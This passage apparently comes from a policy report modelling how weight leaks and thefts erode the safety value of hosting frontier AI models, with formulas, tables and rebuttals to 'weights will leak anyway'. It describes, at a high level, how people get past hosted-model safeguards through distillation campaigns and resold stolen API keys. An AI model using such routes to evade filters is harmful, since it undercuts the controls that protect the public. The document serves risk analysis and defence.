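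The trend in the gap is only weak evidence that distillation is closing it. Epoch's average gap rose from three months to four while the reported distillation campaigns grew to millions of exchanges. Open models might have fallen much further behind without distillation, but nobody can observe that. The House committee on homeland security and the researchers who spoke to Dmitri Alperovitch credited distillation with much of China's progress, and they may know of evidence that is not public.

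Distillation should also transfer dangerous abilities less well than general ones. The copier sees only the answers that the host's filters let through, so a distillation campaign against Claude would collect plenty of programming and reasoning but few detailed answers about making a virus more harmful. These filters would not limit someone who stole the weights. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models on browser exploits. That would fit this account, but a shortage of computing power or specialised training could also explain the gap.

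A copied model ends the original's lead over freely available models only if somebody publishes the copy. Moonshot and Z.ai publish most of their models. Alibaba has published many, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, two of its stronger recent models, as available only through an API. If Alibaba used copied answers to improve those two, its customers would get a more capable hosted model, but Alibaba would still control who could use it.

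### What keeps the window open longer

A developer can keep a hosted model ahead for longer by not offering it to the public. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 companies, so most would-be copiers could not collect its answers. Other companies still made progress on their own, and Kimi K3 succeeded at AISI's simulated attack within four months of the Mythos announcement. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also warns that limiting access to biological AI models may leave outsiders knowing less about what the models can do.

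The published gaps run from one model's release to another's, so they also leave out the time a developer has the finished weights before releasing the model. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights when OpenAI began using the model internally would have been ahead of freely available models for about six months longer than the gap between releases suggests. A model that its developer never releases may stay ahead even longer, and so be worth stealing for longer, because competitors have nothing to copy and may not know what it can do.

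Publishers can also extend a hosted model's lead by delaying the release of weights. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model under controlled conditions while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. This gave defenders some time to fix flaws, but it extended the lead by only two weeks, and anyone who downloaded the weights afterwards could remove the new safeguards.

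Longer delays would require more developers to hold back. The delay ends when any one of them publishes a sufficiently dangerous model, so its length depends on the least cautious capable developer. If five developers could publish such a model and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, and real developers watch one another, which could make restraint spread or collapse. Government pressure on them is uneven. Cyber-risk reviews under the White House's voluntary framework cover some closed models but not yet open ones, according to The Next Web.

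There are some signs that developers are moving towards hosting. NTI notes that Alibaba may be turning to closed releases. Meta, which published the Llama models, offered Muse Spark only through its own services in April 2026. These decisions may have more to do with money than with safety, and a company can reverse them with its next model. But when a developer hosts its best model, this helps keep hosted models ahead of freely available ones just as effectively whether the motive is commercial or cautious.

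### Retired models

When a company retires a hosted model, customers lose access, but the weights usually still exist. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future unreleased models that its staff use heavily. A retired model's weights could therefore still be leaked or stolen long after customers stop using it.

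For most retired models, a leak or theft of the weights adds little expected harm. By the time a model is a year or two old, people can usually download something better. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 on Epoch's index in May 2025, and by April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 was more than 8 points ahead of it. The main danger would be that the stolen model had a particular skill, perhaps in biology, that newer open models still lacked.

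Retired weights are also easier to protect, because the company can keep them encrypted on a few offline disks, as long as it deletes the copies left on serving machines and in old backups.

Anthropic also keeps models it has not released. A company may have withheld such a model because it was unusually dangerous, and open models may not match it for years. Its weights could then be the most valuable in storage, even though no customer has used them.

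## Calculating the discount over a model's lifetime

The evidence suggests that the control window is several months for most models, while the escape rate could be anywhere from a few percent to tens of percent a year and the surviving share anywhere from close to zero to about 90%. These three quantities determine the discount. The calculation here is original, although one published paper uses the same mathematics for a related question.

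### From one escape to a formula

Suppose that hosting a model prevents six incidents over a control window of six months, one each month. If the weights leak after two months and hosting prevents nothing from then on, four of the six incidents happen, and the company loses 67% of the safety advantage of hosting. The loss ranges from all of the advantage if the leak happens on the first day to almost none if it happens on the last. If a leak is equally likely at any time in the window, the average loss from a leak is half.

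The discount is therefore roughly the chance of an escape during the window, times one half, times the fraction of the advantage that an escape destroys. At an escape rate of 10% a year, the chance of an escape within six months is about 5%. If an escape destroys the whole advantage, the discount is about 2.5%.

This shortcut fails when an escape is likely, because a likely escape tends to come early and so costs more than half. The exact version starts from the chance that the company still has exclusive control at time *t*. With a constant escape rate *h*, that chance is e^(−*ht*). Its average over a window of length *W* is the fraction of the window that the company can expect to pass before any escape:

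(1 − e^(−*hW*)) / (*hW*)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the expected fraction of the window during which someone else has the weights. During that time the company keeps only the surviving share, *k*, of the advantage. So:

discount = (1 − *k*) × [1 − (1 − e^(−*hW*)) / (*hW*)]

When *hW* is small, this is close to the shortcut, (1 − *k*)*hW*/2. The table gives the discount when no safety value survives an escape (*k* = 0).

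| Escape rate per year | Window of 6 months | Window of 1 year | Window of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 9.4% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 21.3% | 48.2% |

The fraction of the hosting advantage lost depends only on the product of *h* and *W*, so doubling the time a model stays ahead has the same effect as doubling its escape rate. A short window keeps the discount small even when security is poor. With an escape rate of 50% a year and a six-month window, the chance of an escape is 22%, and the company keeps almost nine-tenths of the hosting advantage on average.

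### When the advantage fades gradually

The formula treats hosting as equally valuable on every day of the window and worthless afterwards, but free models may catch up on one dangerous task at a time. Tse and colleagues also warn that comparing a model with others on release day does not show how much harm it can do later, because people go on training and adapting it. A stolen model could therefore remain more dangerous than a free model that matches it on tests.

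Suppose instead that the advantage shrinks by the same proportion each month. If *T* is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value, the discount is:

discount = (1 − *k*) × *hT* / (1 + *hT*)

The two formulas give nearly the same result when *T* is half of *W*. At 10% a year, a three-year window gives 13.6% and a *T* of 18 months gives 13.0%.

The second formula also applies when the advantage stays constant until somebody publishes an equally dangerous model at an unpredictable time. *T* is then the average wait. With an average wait of six months and an escape rate of 10%, the discount is 4.8%, almost double the 2.5% for a window of exactly six months. Uncertainty about the window raises the discount because some possible windows are much longer than average, and those contain most of the harm that hosting prevents and most of the time in which a thief can act. This matters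 for biology, where the plausible range runs from two months to well over a year.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) derives the equivalent expression for a company deciding whether to release a model that could help both attackers and defenders. If people without access find a substitute at a constant rate λ, and future harm is discounted at a rate ρ, they have a substitute for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of discounted time. Replacing λ with *h* and ρ with 1/*T* gives *hT*/(1 + *hT*).

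Commey's λ, however, adds together the rates of leaks, theft, distillation, resold access, independent development and rival releases. In this report, rival releases and published copies made by distillation close the control window and are not part of *h*, so his rates are not estimates of *h*. For illustration, he assumes in his baseline that a sophisticated adversary waits about a year on average for a substitute.

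### Choosing the inputs

An escape rate of 2% a year fits the record of 17 company-years without a confirmed theft, but it would be right only if capable thieves rarely try or companies usually stop them. The Metaculus forecast and the public losses of the NSA's and CIA's hacking tools both suggest a rate of 5%, and a rate of about twice that, 10%, allows for thefts that nobody hears about. A rate of 50% would fit a company that a leading state has made a top target. The record does not rule this out, because such a state would try to keep a successful theft secret.

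Holding *h* constant is a simplification. Jain and colleagues describe how the weights of a model in public use stay exposed for as long as the service runs, but *h* may change as attackers' tools improve or if a company moves an older model to fewer machines.

Open-weight models trail the best hosted models in general ability by four to eight months, so six months is a middle estimate for the window. It may be much shorter for biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best hosted model on tests of practical laboratory knowledge related to biological risk. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. If those tests measured what a weapon-maker needs, stealing OpenAI's hosted model that month would have added almost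 nothing to what open-weight models already offered. But similar scores on one set of questions don't show that a novice would get equally useful help from each model.

A three-year window would require open developers to stop catching up. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November 2026 that free distribution of Chinese models was a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and that China had begun to make money from it. If Chinese developers kept their best models for paying customers, hosted models elsewhere could stay ahead for much longer. A three-year window also fits a company that withholds an unusually dangerous model that nobody else has matched.

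The escape rate and the window are probably linked. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, points out that stolen frontier weights are worth little if open models are only a couple of months behind. He sees more value in an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. A model with a long lead is therefore a more attractive target, so the most realistic cells of the table run from the upper left, where lead and risk are both small, to the lower right, where both are large.

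The surviving share depends most on whether the escape is public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats a leak as equivalent to publication, since the public then has the model and nobody can undo it, so the table sets *k* to zero. The true figure is probably a little higher because running a large model takes money and skill. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that if developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power for each answer, someone who steals the weights still has to pay for that computing. This would be the largest cost for a thief who wants to serve millions of people, but a lone attacker who needs a few hundred good answers would pay far less. Running costs therefore protect less against biological misuse than against large-scale fraud or surveillance.

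### Public leaks and private thefts

A company faces both kinds of escape at once, and they reduce the safety value of hosting by very different amounts. States are more likely to succeed at theft than to publish what they take. Banerjee thinks a state would avoid publishing stolen weights because the theft would become known and seriously damage its diplomatic relations. He suggests that a developer could easily prove the copy was its own, for example by training the model to react to a secret phrase. He thinks hacktivists who believe in open models are more likely to publish stolen weights, but doubts that they could steal them.

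To include both, split *h* into a public leak rate and a private theft rate. The first formula with *k* = 0 gives *P*, the expected fraction of the window that follows a public leak, when *h* is the public leak rate alone. Using the combined rate gives the fraction that follows any escape. The difference between the two results, *S*, is the fraction during which only a thief has a copy. Then:

discount = (1 − *k* for leaks) × *P* + (1 − *k* for thefts) × *S*

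For biological weapons, the rough estimates are that 15% of hosting's safety value survives a public leak and 83% survives a state theft. For cyberattacks, the estimates are 6% and 46%. The state-theft figures allow for a 10% chance that the state's copy becomes public. The table combines these shares with three illustrative pairs of escape rates.

| Public leak rate | Private theft rate | Biology, 6 months | Biology, 3 years | Cyber, 6 months | Cyber, 3 years |
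|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 8% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 6.7% | 28.9% |

In the middle row, public leaks are a fifth of the expected escapes but cause more than half of the biological loss. A company worried mainly about biological weapons should therefore care more about careless insiders and criminals who might spread the weights than their numbers alone suggest. Most of the cyberattack loss in that row comes from private theft.

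Each of these discounts is smaller than the one for *k* = 0. If most thieves keep their copies private, a company with a 50% total escape rate would lose about 13% of its biological hosting advantage over three years, rather than 48%. If a state shared its copy with companies that publish their models, the loss would move back towards 48%.

### Doubt about the escape rate

Nobody knows the escape rate to within a factor of ten, and averaging the possible rates before applying the formula overstates the expected discount. Suppose that 2% and 50% a year are equally likely and the window is three years. The average rate of 26% gives a discount of 30.6%. Applying the formula to each rate separately gives discounts of 2.9% and 48.2%, which average 25.6%.

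The difference arises because weights can escape only once. Raising the rate from 2% to 26% adds far more to the loss than raising it from 26% to 50%, because at high rates the weights have probably already escaped. The correction hardly matters over a six-month window, where the discount is 6.0% with the two rates kept separate and 6.2% at the average rate.

Time without an escape is also evidence that the escape rate is low. If a company could be sure that no escape had happened in the first year, the chance that its true rate was 50% would fall from one half to 38%, and its expected rate for the following year would fall from 26% to 20%. A company that cannot detect thefts should adjust much less, because it would see no sign of an escape whether nobody got in or an intruder left no trace. It needs good logs and monitoring to justify greater confidence.

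### When one breach takes several models

Companies rarely store only one model. Suppose a company has three, each dangerous in a different way and with a 10% chance of escaping in a year. If it keeps them in separate systems and the escapes are independent, it has a 27% chance of losing at least one and a 0.1% chance of losing all three. If one breach would expose them all, it has a 10% chance of losing all three and otherwise loses none. It loses 0.3 models a year on average in both cases, so the discount is the same. But losing all three in one year is much more likely with shared storage, and the harm could exceed that of three separate escapes if governments and defenders had to respond to all of them at once.

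The discount is larger when several companies host models that can replace one another. If four companies host equally dangerous models, a public leak at any of them closes the control window for all four. In the middle row of the table of leaks and thefts, each company has a public leak rate of 2%. Counting the other three companies' leaks raises the rate to 8%, and the biological discount over six months rises from 0.8% to 2.0%. A company can't remove the risk of leaks at the others by improving its own security.

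Breaches at different companies may also have a common cause. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI #192* that OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Cathedral's testers reached Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other suppliers. Nobody has suggested that Slack holds weights, but staff discuss their systems there, and a flaw in a shared supplier could help an intruder at both companies. If two interchangeable models leak on the same day, the second leak adds little harm, so a common cause does less damage when the models are similar.

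An undetected intruder is a worse problem, because they can take each new model as soon as the company finishes it. In the formula, the weights are secure on the first day. If a state already has access to the company's systems and takes each later model on the first day of its window, the discount for those models is 1 − *k* whatever the escape rate. With the shares used above, that is 17% for biology and 54% for cyber. Banerjee would not be surprised if a thief got many chances, but he suggests there might be only one, since a company would tighten its security after a theft. This would happen only if the company discovered the theft.

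### When an escaped copy is worse than a published one

The surviving share, *k*, is negative if the stolen version is more dangerous than the one the company would have published. In the earlier example, *k* was −33%, so the factor 1 − *k* is 1.33. This raises a discount of 13.6% to 18.1%, and one of 48.2% to 64.3%.

The discount can exceed 100%, meaning that hosting the model did more harm in expectation than publishing the safer version at the start would have done. At 10% a year over three years, this happens only if an immediate escape would cause more than 48 incidents, compared with ten from publication. The threshold falls to about 16 incidents at 50% a year over three years, and rises to about 250 at 10% a year over six months.

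These conditions are most plausible when a company with poor security spends years storing a version of a dangerous model that has no safeguards. Publishing that version would be no better than having it leaked or stolen. The company can reduce the danger by deleting copies it no longer needs, or by testing versions without safeguards only on its most secure machines.

### The claim that weights will leak anyway

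When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work" and would only disadvantage the US and its allies, according to South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead* (2024). He wrote that America's adversaries were "great at espionage" and that stealing models that fit on a thumb drive was relatively easy, as quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*. On this view, if theft is certain, a company might as well give everyone the benefits of the model.

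Even if an escape wiped out hosting's whole advantage from then on, hosting would lose half its advantage over a six-month window only if the escape rate were about 3.2 a year, which means an average wait of under four months. None of the forecasts or comparisons with other secrets comes near that rate for a single company. Weights that are certain to escape within ten years can still be secure for the six months that matter.

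The argument also wrongly assumes that theft by China has the same effect as publication. If China's government steals a model and keeps it to itself, the host can still stop a lone attacker elsewhere from using it. Zuckerberg was writing about competition between states, where this difference matters less. Meta, which he ran, had also built its AI strategy on publishing models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, according to Fortune (2025).

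Commey supports part of Zuckerberg's case. If powerful attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding a model delays the defenders more than the attackers. If a state already has an equivalent model, hosting gives up defensive benefits without weakening that state. In Commey's baseline, publishing a model with removable safeguards does better than permanent control, and the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start and then publish.

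But these results depend mainly on assumptions other than theft. Commey assumes that publication has larger benefits than hosting, such as privacy, competition and local control, and finds that varying these benefits changes the ranking of policies at least as much as varying how quickly adversaries find substitutes. He also separates well-resourced attackers from opportunistic ones, who have almost no other way to get the capability and so gain nearly all of it from publication. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control is best in 2.5% of those with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not real-world probabilities. They suggest, however, that the strongest case for publishing depends on the benefits of openness and the amount of misuse it would cause, and that the inevitability of theft adds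 little to that case.

Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* also disputes that theft is inevitable. He grants that AI companies do not do enough to stop the most capable states, and that competition discourages them from slowing down to do so. But he points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands, and that the organisations behind secure web connections routinely protect keys worth billions of dollars while billions of people rely on them. As with those keys, very few people need direct access to weights. He aims to make stealing the most important weights cost more than recreating them. Because he argues about what companies could achieve, his case is better evidence for a low escape rate in the future than in 2026.

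Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting AI capabilities gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely. They add that restriction depends on a single chokepoint, so a breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it. They would rather invest in resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

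A short window limits both the total harm that hosting can prevent and what an escape can destroy, which is why the discount in the six-month column is so small. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a delay can give defenders time to prepare. They argue against relying on restriction, but they don't argue for publishing every model at once. Hosting also supports resilience, since a few months of it give the people who run hospitals and power grids more time to find and fix flaws in their systems.

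### The claim that no theft has happened

No frontier lab has confirmed a theft of its weights, but that isn't a reason to ignore the discount, because the escape rate could still be high. The record is consistent with a rate of up to about 16% a year for thefts that become public, and a much higher rate for those that don't.

Ignoring the discount would be a small mistake for a model with a short lead. At 16% a year, the discount is at most 3.9% over a six-month window, but 20.6% over three years. The record is therefore much less reassuring about a model that its developer has withheld because nobody else can match it. Such models may also attract more thieves than the products that make up most of the record.

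Companies also cannot use the record of past thefts to anticipate the first one. In its 2024 assessment of weight security, RAND said that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, companies would have to start investing immediately to reach sufficient security. Nobody had confirmed a theft at the time, and a company that waited for a confirmed theft before investing would have been too late to protect the stolen model.

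### The claim that weak API controls make escape irrelevant

People already get around the controls on hosted models, so an escape of the weights may seem to change little. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports one method, described by Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant. Criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and steal the keys that let software use AI models. Other criminals collect these keys and resell access. One service, Jet Night, offered supposedly unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250.

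Weak controls do reduce the safety value lost in an escape. In the running example, hosting prevents six of ten incidents. If the escape rate is 10% a year over three years and none of hosting's benefit survives an escape, the expected loss is 0.8 incidents. If the controls prevented only one incident in ten, the expected loss would be 0.14. The discount is 13.6% in both cases, but it applies to a smaller advantage when the controls are weak.

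Resold access may be less useful to an attacker than the weights. The host's filters can still block a Jet Night customer's requests, and the access is unreliable and, unlike a copy of the weights, can be revoked. One supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google's researchers think happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys.

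A criminal group that stole a frontier model could also rent it out through resellers like Jet Night, which already have customers, payment systems and advertising. That is a reason to use a lower surviving share for theft by criminals than for theft by a state.

The argument also treats the controls as fixed. In October 2026 Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times' *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had reason to present its safeguards favourably, and outsiders have not checked the figure. According to the same reporting, which is based on anonymous sources, the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Even so, a host can tighten weak controls within months, but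 the new controls do not apply to a stolen copy of the model.

### When better security adds more than better filters

A company can use the size of the discount to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on protecting the weights or on improving its API controls. Let *c* be the fraction of the harm from publishing the weights that the controls prevent while the weights are secure (60% in the running example), and let *D* be the discount. Hosting then prevents *c* × (1 − *D*) of that harm.

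Suppose that for the same price the company could halve either the discount or the harm that gets past its controls. Better security would prevent a further *cD*/2 of the harm, and better controls would prevent a further (1 − *c*)(1 − *D*)/2. Better security would prevent more harm whenever *c* + *D* is greater than 1.

For a model with a six-month lead and an escape rate of 10%, the discount is at most 2.5%, so improving security prevents more harm than improving the controls only if the controls already prevent over 97.5% of the harm. In the running example, halving the controls' failures would prevent about two more incidents, while halving the discount would prevent fewer than 0.1. Better controls would probably also prevent more harm than better security for most publicly available hosted models, so a company that wants to reduce harm should usually start with its filters, identity checks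 and monitoring.

With a three-year lead and an escape rate of 50%, the discount is 48%. Halving the discount would prevent about 1.4 incidents, compared with 1.0 from better controls. But halving the escape rate to 25% reduces the discount only to 30%, which prevents 1.1 incidents, about as many as better controls would.

Better controls make the weights more worth protecting, because a leak or theft would then undo more of the controls' protection. If a company's controls prevented 95% of the harm, security would add more than improving the controls further once the discount passed 5%. The extreme case is a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself. Outsiders can't use it, so *c* is close to 100% for misuse by outsiders, and nearly all the remaining risk from them comes from theft.

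The two kinds of harm can also call for different spending on the same model. Lone attackers mostly have to get past the host's filters, so better filters would prevent more of the harm they might do than better security would. A state that the host already blocks by region and identity check has more to gain from stealing the weights, so better security would do more to stop it.

Security also has to be in place earlier than safeguards such as filters. A company can repair a failed filter within days, but strengthening its data centres after a theft protects only its next model.
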